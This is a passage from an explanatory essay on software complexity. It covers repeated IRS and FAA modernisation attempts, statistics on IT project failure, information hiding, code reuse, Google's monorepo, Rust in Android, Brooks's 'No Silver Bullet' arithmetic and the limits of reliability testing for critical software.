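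Comparing first and second attempts tells us more than the auditors' lists do. ERAM had many of the same management faults as the Advanced Automation System. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in Program and Contract Management Contribute to ERAM Delays* (2012) criticised an unrealistic schedule, tests that couldn't reproduce real conditions, and managers who ignored early warnings. The FAA had also put the work into one huge contract again. Yet ERAM succeeded, so bad management alone probably didn't make the first project fail. ERAM had a narrower job, which suggests that the complexity of the original plan mattered, although Lockheed Martin also had the benefit of twenty more years of progress in hardware and programming tools.

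At the FBI, management seems to have mattered more than complexity. Virtual Case File failed, but Sentinel, which had much the same purpose, recovered after the FBI changed who did the work and how.

The auditors' job is to examine how agencies spend money and supervise contractors, so they are bound to find poor supervision more often than an intrinsic limit of software, even if both exist.

### The tax files the IRS couldn't replace

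The IRS keeps the accounts of individual taxpayers in the Individual Master File, which began operating in 1962, according to FCW (2016). Programmers wrote it in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and in the business language COBOL. The IRS has been trying to replace it since the 1970s.

| Attempt | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Replace the master file | President Carter suspended it in 1978 over privacy |
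| 1985–1995 | Modernise the tax systems, possibly for more than $8 billion | Congress stopped it after about $2 billion |
| CADE, until 2009 | Replace the master file for $66 million by late 2001 | The IRS stopped it after about $400 million |
| CADE 2, since 2010 | Complete the second phase by January 2014 | Unfinished, after about $2 billion by September 2024 |

Government Executive's *Road to Perdition* (2004) is the source for the first row and the $2 billion lost in the second attempt. FCW instead reports that the IRS admitted in 1997 to wasting $4 billion on modernisation. The figures for CADE (Customer Account Data Engine) come from the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Business Systems Modernization Program* (2024).

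Complexity didn't cause all of these failures. Carter's decision was political. GAO (1996) described "pervasive management and technical weaknesses" in the second attempt. CADE partly worked, since it was processing about 40 million tax returns a year when the IRS abandoned it. Work on CADE 2 stopped in 2022 because the IRS needed $400 million to clear a backlog of paper returns and letters. In March 2025 the IRS paused all its modernisation programmes while it reconsidered its priorities, as GAO's *Information Technology* (September 2025) explains.

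Even so, four attempts over almost fifty years are too many to blame on bad luck. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA), calls CADE 2 one of the most complex modernisation programmes in the federal government. Among these projects, the IRS's attempts are the strongest case for a local stall, because the IRS knew for decades what it wanted to change and couldn't do it, while the FAA replaced a system of similar age.

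The IRS kept the old system running. It updates the system for new tax laws, and in the 2022 financial year the agency processed 263 million returns and other forms. In Hanson's terms, its programmers could still change the content but not the architecture. For example, they could add a new tax credit, but they couldn't easily give the whole agency near-real-time access to accounts or rewrite the system in a language that new staff know. Few people at the IRS are familiar with the old languages, apart from some employees who are old enough to retire.

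Replacing a system like this is harder than writing a new one of the same size. The original programmers could start with a few functions, whereas a full replacement has to do everything on its first day. Some of the rules may exist only in the old code, so the team first has to extract them, a step the IRS calls "logic harvesting". The tax laws also keep changing while the team works.

A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows how much the last problem matters. Suppose the old system contains *N* rules, and that legislators change *c* of them each year, spread evenly across the system. A team rewrites *r* rules a year. If *x* rewritten rules are up to date, *cx*/*N* of them go out of date each year and need rewriting again, so

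dx/dt = r − cx/N

A team that starts from nothing finishes, with *x* = *N*, after

t = −(N/c) ln(1 − c/r)

years. If *r* is no larger than *c*, it never finishes. The alternative is to replace one part at a time. Once a new part is in use, the ordinary maintenance staff can keep it up to date, as they did with the old one, so the team only needs *N*/*r* years. With 10,000 rules and 500 changes a year, the results are as follows.

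| Rules rewritten per year | Replacing everything at once | Replacing one part at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 8 years | 7 years |
| 750 | 22 years | 13 years |
| 500 | Never | 20 years |

For a fast team, the method makes little difference. A team half as fast takes nearly three times as long if it replaces everything at once, and a team a third as fast stalls. Interruptions also do more damage. If a team loses its funding for a year halfway through, about 250 of its finished rules go out of date. The model leaves out the work of connecting new parts to old ones, which can be considerable, so it makes replacement by parts look somewhat easier than it is.

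The IRS has moved in that direction. *Annual Assessment of the Business Systems Modernization Program* describes an earlier decision to build on existing systems instead of replacing them completely. The IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that a new processing engine has carried out two critical steps in handling individual accounts since mid-2025. Programmers have also moved several of the preceding steps from the old code to Java, a more modern language, and used AI tools to improve the new code. Other steps still run on the old code, and work on finalising accounts had not begun. Moving cautiously can also cost money. Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024) reports that the IRS put off switching to the engine until after the 2025 tax season.

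### What old systems cost the government

The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically report spending about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (July 2025). The share was about 75% in the 2015 financial year. GAO's *Information Technology* (2016) also found that 5,233 of about 7,000 federal IT investments were spent entirely on operations and maintenance.

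This looks like the upkeep model's prediction that maintenance gradually crowds out new work, but the 80% covers all information technology, including computers, and not just software. Some of the IRS plan's figures for the 2025 financial year show how much difference that makes.

| IRS budget line | Development ($ million) | Operations and maintenance ($ million) | Share on operations and maintenance |
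|---|---|---|---|
| Tax account software | 194 | 98 | 34% |
| Laptops, support and other services for staff | 18 | 302 | 94% |
| Mainframes and other computing | 0 | 400 | 100% |

Operations and maintenance take up 79% of the combined spending on these three lines, almost the same as the government-wide share. For the tax software, which contains some of the oldest code, the share is only about a third. That line is unusual because the IRS is replacing the software, so other old programs may well have a higher share. Still, a large part of the often-cited 80% would remain even if every program were easy to change.

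GAO's findings on individual systems are better evidence of a stall. In 2019 it named ten old systems as most in need of modernisation, and by February 2025 agencies had finished three. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last. GAO's 2025 list has eleven systems, aged 23 to 60 years. Eight use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses. Two of the eleven, at the Defense and Energy departments, had no modernisation plan, so lack of effort may explain part of the delay.

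Smaller projects have also failed. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that the Interior Department's attempt to replace an oil and gas data system failed after its cost tripled to $40 million.

### How often do projects fail?

Auditors and journalists write about the worst cases, so their accounts don't show how common such cases are. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), a *Harvard Business Review* article. Costs exceeded the budget by 27% on average, but one project in six had an overrun averaging 200%. Those projects alone would add 33% to the overall average, so if the rounded figures are taken at face value, the other five-sixths came in about 8% under budget on average.

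ERAM's overrun was ordinary on this scale. The Advanced Automation System's estimate tripled, which puts it in the worst sixth, and CADE cost about six times its estimate without replacing the master file. Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample came mostly from US public agencies, so it may not represent software companies well.

People more often quote the Standish Group, a research firm. Its first *CHAOS* report, in 1994, classed 16% of software projects as successful, 53% as "challenged" and 31% as cancelled. A successful project had to finish on time and on budget with all the functions first specified. ERAM wasn't a success by that definition, although it runs every en-route centre in the continental United States.

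Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) that this definition measures the accuracy of estimates more than the quality of projects. A manager who doubles every estimate will have a high success rate, while one who gives honest estimates will miss about half of them. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold questioned the 1994 report's average cost overrun of 189%, because other surveys found average overruns of about a third. They suspected that Standish had asked for stories of failure. Standish's figures are therefore weak evidence of how often software projects fail, and weaker evidence that complexity is responsible.

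IEEE Spectrum's *Trillions Spent and Big Software Projects Are Still Failing* (2025) concludes that success rates haven't markedly improved in twenty years, while annual spending on information technology rose from $1.7 trillion to $5.6 trillion in constant dollars. It lists an inability to handle complexity among the usual causes of failure, along with unrealistic goals, unmanaged risks and failures of imagination. It also predicts that AI programming tools won't quickly rescue large projects, mainly because of the trade-offs and office politics involved, which would be limits on organisations more than on software.

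A constant failure rate may seem to show that programmers have learned nothing. But people choose what to attempt, and they tend to attempt more once the old jobs become easy. Suppose the chance that a project of size *s* fails is

s/(s + c)

where *c* is the size at which half of all projects fail with current methods. If *c* is 100,000 lines and people attempt programs of that size, half of them fail. Better methods then raise *c* to a million lines. Only 9% of programs with 100,000 lines now fail, but if people respond by attempting programs with a million lines, half of those fail. The failure rate hasn't changed, although the programs that succeed are ten times as large.

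The same failure rate would result if methods and ambitions had both stood still, so we can't tell from the overall rate whether they did. Growth in spending doesn't answer the question either, because organisations may be buying more projects of the same size. We would need failure rates for similar jobs at different dates. Air traffic control and the FBI's case files come close to that comparison, since later projects succeeded where earlier ones had failed. But two cases are too few to give a rate, and people who try a job again can learn from the first attempt. The IRS had the same opportunity to learn and still failed repeatedly.

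## Which practices allowed larger systems to be built?

An early version of OS/360 had about 400,000 statements. In January 2015, Google's programmers shared a collection of about two billion lines. Unlike OS/360, that collection is many separate programs, but they share code, and a change to a shared part can break any program that uses it. If each change had required more work as the code grew, Google should have had serious trouble maintaining it.

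To change a program, programmers have to write the new code, find everything else it affects, and make sure it hasn't broken anything. They have found ways to reduce the work each step takes.

### High-level languages

Early programmers wrote instructions for one machine. To multiply hours by an hourly rate, they might load one number into a register, multiply it by another and store the result, while keeping track of where each value was. A programmer using a high-level language can write a single statement, such as *pay = hours × rate*, and the compiler generates the machine instructions. The source code is shorter, which reduces the work of writing it and of reading it later to make changes.

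Brooks thought high-level languages had done more than anything else for programmers' productivity. He reported that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain, a figure based on opinion rather than measurement. He also thought the largest savings from languages were over by 1986, because once a language has spared programmers from managing registers, it has less accidental work left to remove. Dan Luu's *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020) replies that Brooks wrote this just before languages that manage memory automatically took over most programming.

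### Parnas's indexing program

A better language makes each edit shorter, but the number of modules that need editing depends on how programmers divide the program. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a program that indexes lines of text, such as titles. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then sorts the resulting versions alphabetically. It would turn "Payroll rules change" into "change Payroll rules", "Payroll rules change" and "rules change Payroll", so that readers can look up the title under any of its words.

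He thought most programmers would follow a flowchart. One module reads the lines into memory, another makes a table of the rearranged lines, a third sorts the table, a fourth prints it, and a master module runs the other four in order. The modules pass data through tables in memory, so everyone who writes a module has to know exactly how the tables are laid out, including that the program packs four characters into each word of memory.

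Parnas's alternative, *information hiding*, hides a design decision in each module so that the rest of the program doesn't depend on it. A storage module holds the lines, and only its programmer knows how it stores them. Any other module that needs the third character of the second word of line 10 calls a function that returns it. Likewise, other modules work the same whether the module that rearranges lines stores the results or computes them on demand.

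He then considered five decisions that somebody might want to change later.

| Change | Modules to edit in the flowchart design | Modules to edit with information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a different input format | Input | Input |
| Stop keeping every line in main memory | All five | Line storage |
| Stop packing four characters into a word | All five | Line storage |
| Store the rearranged lines in full, not as a table of positions | Rearranging, sorting, output | Rearranging |
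| Sort entries as they are needed, not all at once | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Making all five changes takes 16 module edits in the flowchart design and five in the information-hiding design. The two designs could produce identical running programs, because they differ only in what people need to know to change them. Turski's assumption that a new module might affect every other module is false where information hiding works.

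Information hiding works only for decisions that the designer expected to change. Parnas admitted that in his own example he had mistakenly specified the order of the rearranged lines, which ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. Hiding a payroll program's tax tables won't help when the company switches from monthly to daily pay. Parnas also warned that calling a function for every character could make a program much slower, unless a tool inserted the function's code directly where it was needed, as modern compilers routinely do.

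Parnas's evidence was modest. A good programmer could write the whole indexing program in a week or two, so he had to treat it as if it were large. Students had used the information-hiding design successfully in a class project, but he said his view that it was easier to understand was a "subjective judgment". Anyone can check the table by reasoning through the two designs, but it doesn't show how often people make such changes to real programs. He also pointed out that the systems people usually cited as problems were already highly modular. OS/360 had over a thousand modules, so dividing a program into modules was not enough.

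### Reusing other people's code

Programmers can also use an existing module instead of writing a new one. At Garmisch, Douglas McIlroy of Bell Labs proposed an industry that would sell standard software parts. In *Mass Produced Software Components*, McIlroy (1969) said that Bell Labs had about 100 general-purpose computers from a dozen manufacturers, and that its programmers wrote much similar software for each. He wanted a catalogue of routines to choose from. For calculating sines, it would offer ten levels of precision, two number formats, five ranges of input and three degrees of protection against bad input, for a total of 300 routines, one for each combination. The supplier would generate these from a few adjustable models.

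In the discussion that followed, d'Agapeyeff objected that small parts weren't economic, because coding one yourself took very little time, while finding out how to load somebody else's might take twice as long. Fraser liked the proposal, but his group had built a generator for file-handling systems that could produce far more versions than anyone could test.

D'Agapeyeff's objection depends on two costs. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (Brooks, 1995), a chapter added to *The Mythical Man-Month*, the consultant Ed Yourdon estimates that a reusable component takes twice the effort of one written for a single job. Brooks thought it was three times. Suppose he was right, and that finding and learning to use the component costs each later user a fraction *f* of the effort of writing a new one. Making the component reusable then costs two extra units of effort, and each later user saves 1 − *f*,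 so the number of later users needed to break even is

2/(1 − f)

If *f* is 0.2, three later users are enough for reuse to break even. If *f* is 0.9, it takes 20. If *f* is 1 or more, as d'Agapeyeff feared, reuse never breaks even.

Mathematical routines were an early success of reuse because *f* was low. Brooks's 1995 chapter quotes Van Snyder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who said that mathematics has standard names for what such routines do, so people can easily find the right one, while rewriting it would take a lot of thought. Other kinds of reuse took longer. The Register (2008) credits McIlroy with putting his ideas into practice in Unix, but in 1995 Brooks still saw much less reuse than people had expected. Capers Jones estimated that experienced programmers took about 30% of their code from private libraries. *Have Software Components finally arrived* (2015) quotes a 2013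 editorial in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's* that announced the end of "40 years in the desert of incompatibility and limited reuse".

The internet has reduced *f* for nearly everything. A programmer can now search for a package, read other people's questions about it, and use a package manager to download it with whatever else it needs. Luu describes having to sort through about a terabyte of log files. With a library for matching text patterns, he wrote the program in a few minutes. He thought that in 1986 he would have been lucky to finish the same code in an hour.

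Companies can reuse whole programs too. Businesses that had rejected standard payroll packages in the 1960s were buying them in the 1980s, and Brooks attributed the change to the falling price of computers. A company with a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program that matched its procedures, but a company buying a $50,000 computer couldn't, so it changed its procedures to suit the package. He thought the packages themselves had improved only a little. Customers had given up some of their requirements, which removed much of the essential complexity. Canada's government did the opposite with Phoenix, customising a commercial product to fit its pay rules.

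This may explain why people disagree about whether the software crisis ever ended. Brian Randell, who co-edited the Garmisch report, wrote in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* that the software package industry, which didn't exist in 1968, had been very successful, but that some large systems built for a single customer still had much the same problems.

Reuse passes some of the upkeep to other people, but it leaves a team dependent on code it doesn't control. Suppose a payroll program uses a tax package and a reporting package, and both use the same package for handling dates. If the tax package needs version 1 of the date package and the reporting package needs version 2, the team usually can't build the payroll program. Potvin and Levenberg (2016), in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, call this the "diamond dependency" problem. They also say that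 updates to open-source libraries commonly break the programs that use them, and that teams which put off updating build up technical debt.

### Two billion lines at Google

Google avoids most diamond dependencies by keeping nearly all its code in one *repository* (a store that records every change) and having a single current version of each library. A programmer who changes a library can simultaneously update everything that uses it, even if that means editing thousands of files.

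Potvin and Levenberg report that more than 25,000 developers used the repository in January 2015. On a typical workday, they made 16,000 changes, and automated systems made another 24,000. During 2014, people changed about 15 million lines a week, roughly the size of the Linux kernel at the time.

Google's two billion lines of code, shared among 25,000 developers, come to 80,000 lines each. In the upkeep model, one person can maintain 50,000 lines, so a team with 80,000 lines per developer couldn't keep up with its existing code, let alone add more. Yet Google's repository was growing exponentially, so either upkeep per line was well below the model's figure, or much of the code needed hardly any.

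Before a change enters Google's repository, automated tools test and analyse it, another programmer reviews it, and an owner of that part of the code approves it. Google's systems then rebuild the programs that depend on the change, and undo it if many of those builds fail.

*Continuous integration* means adding each change to the shared code and testing it straight away, and it matters more as a team grows. If one change in a hundred breaks something, a team that makes ten changes a day will break the program on about one day in ten. With 100 changes a day, it will do so on 63% of days, and with 16,000 there would be about 160 new faults every day. If programmers tested only at night, they would have to work out which of thousands of changes had caused each failure. Testing changes one at a time identifies the faulty change while its author still remembers what it was for.

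Microsoft experienced the alternative when it developed Windows 2000. According to Luu, its 1,400 developers were working on about 30 million lines of code, and their version-control system couldn't handle branches, so they copied the entire source code and merged the copies by hand. On a good day they could merge about 100 changes, and on a bad day none, because the people responsible for building Windows were busy fixing it. Even at 100 changes a day, each developer could merge an average of only one change every 14 working days. Google's developers averaged about two changes every three days, or roughly nine times as many. Microsoft's changes may have been larger, so Google's developers weren't necessarily nine times as productive, but a team that can merge only 100 changes a day gains little from hiring more developers.

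All this takes Google a lot of work. After several years of experiments, it found no version-control system on the market that could handle a single repository of that size, so it wrote its own. Another tool, Rosie, splits a clean-up that affects the whole repository into small pieces and sends each one to the right reviewers. Rosie became so popular with programmers that reviewers faced a constant stream of minor changes, and in 2013 Google set up a committee to decide which clean-ups were worth doing.

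Easy sharing also weakens information hiding. Potvin and Levenberg report that developers read each other's code and come to rely on details that its authors never meant to support and then struggle to remove. Teams also add dependencies without much thought. In 2011 Google made new interfaces private by default, so a team has to choose to let others use its code, and Potvin and Levenberg wished it had done so earlier. They were describing their own employer's system and had no comparison group, so their article is good evidence that a company can work at this scale, but not that a single repository is the best way to do it.

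### Memory errors in Android

Google has published better measurements for memory errors. A program written in C or C++ can write past the end of a block of memory, or keep using a block after releasing it, and attackers can often exploit these errors to take control of a device. *Memory-safe* languages prevent most of them. The Rust compiler prevents many by rejecting code that might contain one before the program runs.

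Around 2019, the Android team started moving new development to memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code as it was.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory-error vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Under 20% | – |

The 2019 count comes from The Hacker News (2025), and the share for 2025 from Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*. The other figures are in Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), which also explains why the number could fall so fast when most of the code was still unsafe. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. If a vulnerability lasts *λ* years on average, the number per line in code that is *t* years old is proportional to

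e^(−t/λ)

With Android's average vulnerability lifetime of about 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 7.4 (e²) times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4. Writing new code in a safer language therefore prevents more vulnerabilities per line than rewriting old code.

The formula also suggests that Rust wasn't the only cause of the decline. If the team had stopped writing unsafe code completely in 2019, the yearly number of memory vulnerabilities should have been about 7.4 times lower by 2024. It was about six times lower, even though programmers were still adding plenty of C++. Something else probably helped, and Google mentions its parallel work on making the unsafe code safer.

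If the 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76% of all vulnerabilities and the 36 in 2024 were 24%, other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 114. Android also grew in those years. In Google's simulation, which used numbers similar to Android's, the code doubled every six years, which is 78% growth in five. So other vulnerabilities may have grown roughly as fast as the code, while memory errors fell sharply.

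Google was surprised to find that Rust made changes easier as well as safer. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Programmers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. He counted only changes by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. But the work wasn't assigned at random, so if developers chose Rust for new, self-contained components and kept C++ for tangled old ones, the C++ changes would have been harder in either language.

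His estimate of vulnerability density is stronger evidence. The team had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, shortly before it would have shipped. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ in the past. People have had less time to find faults in the Rust code because it is newer, but even another hundred vulnerabilities would raise the density to only about 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the C and C++ figure. The potential vulnerability was in the roughly 4% of Rust code that programmers have marked as *unsafe*, which permits some operations that the compiler can't check. Most of the remaining risk is also in that code.

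### The arithmetic of "No Silver Bullet"

If languages, libraries and testing tools had already brought large gains, one might expect the next tool to bring another. Brooks thought this unlikely, because most of the past gains had come from removing accidental difficulty, and only so much of that was left. If a fraction *a* of the effort is accidental, removing all of it leaves 1 − *a*, so the work gets faster by a factor of at most

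1/(1 − a)

If half the effort is accidental, removing all of it at most doubles productivity. A tenfold gain requires at least 90% of the effort to be accidental. By the same arithmetic, if high-level languages brought a fivefold gain without reducing the essential work, at least 80% of the earlier effort must have been accidental. Real tools fall short of these limits because they don't remove all the accidental work. If 90% of the effort is accidental and a tool makes that part ten times faster, the remaining effort is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original, a gain of only about 5.3 times.

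Brooks was sure that accidental work no longer took up nine-tenths of the effort. In the 1995 chapter he put it at "about half or less", but said this was only his opinion, though somebody could in principle measure it. Luu's opinion is that the accidental share of his own work is far above nine-tenths.

Luu's more interesting objection is that we can estimate the share of accidental difficulty only for tasks people already attempt. He describes a routine query at work that used about a year's worth of processor time and returned an answer in minutes. In 1986 it would have needed several of the world's fastest supercomputers, so no ordinary company would have considered it. Accidental difficulty made the task impossible then, so estimates of how programmers spent their time would not have included it. Brooks's formula may correctly predict how much faster people can do existing tasks and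 still be little help in predicting which new ones they will be able to do.

Another common reply is that many small gains add up. Seven improvements of 40% each would make programmers more than ten times as productive. Brooks did not dispute this. His claim was about *single* developments, and he predicted that the innovations of 1986 could together bring a tenfold gain. However, his formula limits the combined effect of tools as well as the effect of each one. If half the effort is accidental, seven tools that remove only accidental effort can at most double productivity. A tenfold gain would require either a larger accidental share than Brooks thought or some tools that reduce essential work.

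Reuse does reduce it, because nobody on the team has to design the part they didn't write. If a team takes a fraction *r* of its program from elsewhere, and accidental effort is spread evenly through the program, the limit becomes

1/((1 − r)(1 − a))

Eliminating the accidental half of the effort and reusing 80% of the program would reduce the effort by a factor of ten, not counting the work of finding the components and learning to use them. With Jones's figure of 30% reuse, the factor is less than three.

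Brooks made much the same point when he wrote that the most radical way to construct software was not to construct it. Even *Yes silver bullet* (2019), a blog post replying to his essay, accepts that software has some inherent complexity that no invention is likely to remove. Luu does identify a weakness in Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental work, though. Brooks thought that reuse could reduce essential work and that improvements to programming languages couldn't, but the same tool for matching text patterns counts as reuse if it comes as a separate package and as a language improvement if it is built in.

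### Hardware and headcount

By 1995 the people Brooks consulted had seen gains, but not tenfold ones. Yourdon reported a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools. Jones compared equivalent programs written ten years apart in the business language COBOL, and believed that *structured programming*, a stricter way of organising code, had brought a threefold gain. Tom DeMarco, another consultant, hadn't seen any organisation improve tenfold. These are consultants' impressions, and Brooks remarked that productivity figures are very hard to define and hard to find. Researchers have rarely tested a practice by giving it to some teams and withholding it from others, which would be expensive for a program that takes hundreds of people several years.

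Without such experiments, it is difficult to separate the effects of better methods from those of better computers. Brooks noted that the price-performance of hardware had improved by a factor of a million in 30 years. He didn't expect faster workstations to help programmers much, because thinking already took up most of their day. Luu points out that slow machines were a major constraint on the Windows 2000 team ten years later. Google's way of working would have been unaffordable on the computers of 1986, since its systems rebuild and test the affected programs after almost every change. Automated testing is a method, but it uses computer time to save programmers' time, so it became more useful as computers got cheaper.

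Companies also hired more people. IBM put about 5,000 person-years into OS/360, and Google's 25,000 developers put in that much time every ten or eleven weeks. Headcount must explain much of the difference in size between OS/360 and Google's codebase, but not all of it. Potvin and Levenberg found that automation was the main reason the number of changes at Google kept rising after 2012.

Lanier's argument doesn't depend much on how much credit hardware, tools and methods each deserve. It requires the burden of complexity to grow faster than all three together could reduce it, and that hadn't happened at Google, at least up to 2015.

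## Can very complex software be made reliable enough to trust?

When a program controls an aircraft, the pilot can't just try again after a failure. Software for jobs like this may hit a reliability limit even if programmers can keep extending it. Google's programmers can extend two billion lines of shared code, but a user whose web search fails can simply repeat it.

### Parnas on missile defence

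In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. His proposal became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). David Parnas, who had proposed information hiding, joined a panel advising SDI on its computing and resigned in June 1985. He explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), a set of eight short essays.

One essay compares software with older kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds at 10 tonnes and at 20, an engineer can be fairly confident about 15, because small changes in load cause small changes in the bridge. Programs don't behave this way, so a payroll program may be right for 39 hours and for 41 but wrong for 40. Like programs, computer chips switch between separate states, but they mostly repeat a few small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively, and software has little repetition of that kind.

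Parnas thought programmers got usable software anyway by trial and error. Companies release a program once the rate of finding new errors has fallen to a level managers can accept, and keep repairing it afterwards. He mentioned programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. SDI's programmers couldn't stage a realistic nuclear attack to test the software, and a real one would be over before they could repair anything. They also didn't know what the enemy's decoys would look like, or which of their own computers would survive.

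Parnas's main conclusion was that people would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This is a limit on trust, since the software might work even though nobody could know that beforehand. He also said that he couldn't build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he didn't expect 20 years of research to change this, which sounds more like a hard ceiling.

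John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected in his note *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. This is true, but it doesn't answer Parnas's point about the enemy. To verify a program, people need a correct description of what it should do, and SDI's planners couldn't write one without knowing what an attack would look like. Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) was more cautious than Parnas, saying that reliable software for the job might be impossible.

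The United States ended SDI in 1993 without building the full system, so nobody learned whether its software could have been made reliable enough to trust. A failure in a smaller missile defence system gave some support to Parnas's view of how software becomes reliable. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. The battery looked for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong place, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The army already had a corrected program, which reached the base the next day. Patriot crews could use such repairs in later attacks, but an SDI crew would probably have faced only one attack.

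### Accidents as a normal property

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will have serious accidents whatever precautions people take. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresaw, and they are *tightly coupled*, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. A payroll system is loosely coupled, because clerks usually have days to correct a wrong payslip. Adding safety devices to a tightly coupled system may not help much, because the devices are more parts that can interact with the rest.

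Perrow used "normal" to mean that accidents are inherent in such a system, not that they are frequent. This makes his theory hard to test, because an accident seems to confirm it but twenty years without one don't refute it. He also gave no accident rate that anyone could check, though the decision to trust a program depends on that rate.

### How much testing would be enough?

Airliner designers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to confirm such a figure by testing. If a program fails on average once every *μ* hours and testers run *n* copies, the time they should expect to wait for *r* failures is

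D = μr/n

A program that fails once in a billion hours would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before failing. Ten copies running at once would produce a failure in about 11,400 years. Butler and Finelli's example is ten times stricter, with one failure per billion ten-hour flights, so ten copies would take about 114,000 years.

Testing for an absence of failures takes even longer. If the failure rate is *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in *T* hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *λ*, testers need this chance to be 5% or less, so they have to run the program for about 3/*λ* hours without a failure. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, that is about three billion hours.

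Testers can also use a program's improvement so far to estimate how many repairs it needs. Butler and Finelli used data on a program that failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults would show up less and less often, so testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

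The testing time required depends heavily on how often a program receives input. Butler and Finelli assumed ten inputs a second, which is typical of flight control. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input an hour needs 32 years of testing to meet the same standard, and one that receives one a month needs only 16 days. So the problem is worst for programs that respond continuously to the outside world.

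Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A short calculation shows why. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate seems equally likely. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

T/(T + t)

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of getting through the next year without a failure. People who know how the programmers designed and checked it can reasonably start from a more favourable assumption, but much of their confidence comes from that assumption and not from the year of running.

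All these results are about what testing can show. Even if a program had no faults, it would take just as many years of testing to show that it was reliable.

### Compounding errors and retries

A common argument for a reliability limit needs only one line of algebra. If a job has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

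pⁿ

If 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is 37%. It rises to 90% if each step has a 99.9% chance. With 1,000 steps at 99% each, it is about one in 23,000.

*Written in Blood*, an article on the dangers of rocketry, compares this arithmetic with the record of the Saturn V, which had roughly a million parts and succeeded in all 13 of its launches. The parts must have been much better than 99% reliable, but not every part had to work. On Apollo 6, two of the second stage's five engines shut down early, and the rocket still reached orbit. NASA's record was far from guaranteed, since the comparable Soviet rocket, the N1, failed in all four of its launches.

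Computers have an advantage over rocket engines because they can often repeat a failed step. Suppose a check catches a fraction *d* of the errors, and the computer repeats the step whenever the check finds one. Let *s* be the chance that the step eventually comes out right. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails, the check notices, and the computer is back where it started:

s = p + (1 − p)ds

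Solving for *s* gives

s = p/(1 − (1 − p)d)

| Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps at 99% each | Success over 1,000 steps at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Catching and retrying nine errors in ten raises a 100-step job's chance of success as much as making each step fail a tenth as often. The retries add only about 1% to the work, though the checks may add much more. Anyone who predicts how AI agents will do on long tasks by multiplying probabilities also has to account for errors that are caught and retried.

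The formula assumes that the outcome of a second attempt is independent of the first. That is often true if the first failed because a network connection dropped or a stray particle flipped a bit in memory. But if the code is wrong, the same input will usually produce the same mistake again. One remedy is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the computer take the majority answer. If three versions each independently fail on one input in a thousand, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

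In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. They had 27 programmers each write a program to the same specification, then ran every version on a million test cases. Most of the versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, partly because different people find the same parts of a problem hard. If all three versions in the earlier example share a fault that affects one input in 10,000, the vote fails more than thirty times as often as the simple calculation predicts. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't confirm independence at the failure rates aircraft need, because that would take as much testing as before.

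### The telephone exchange

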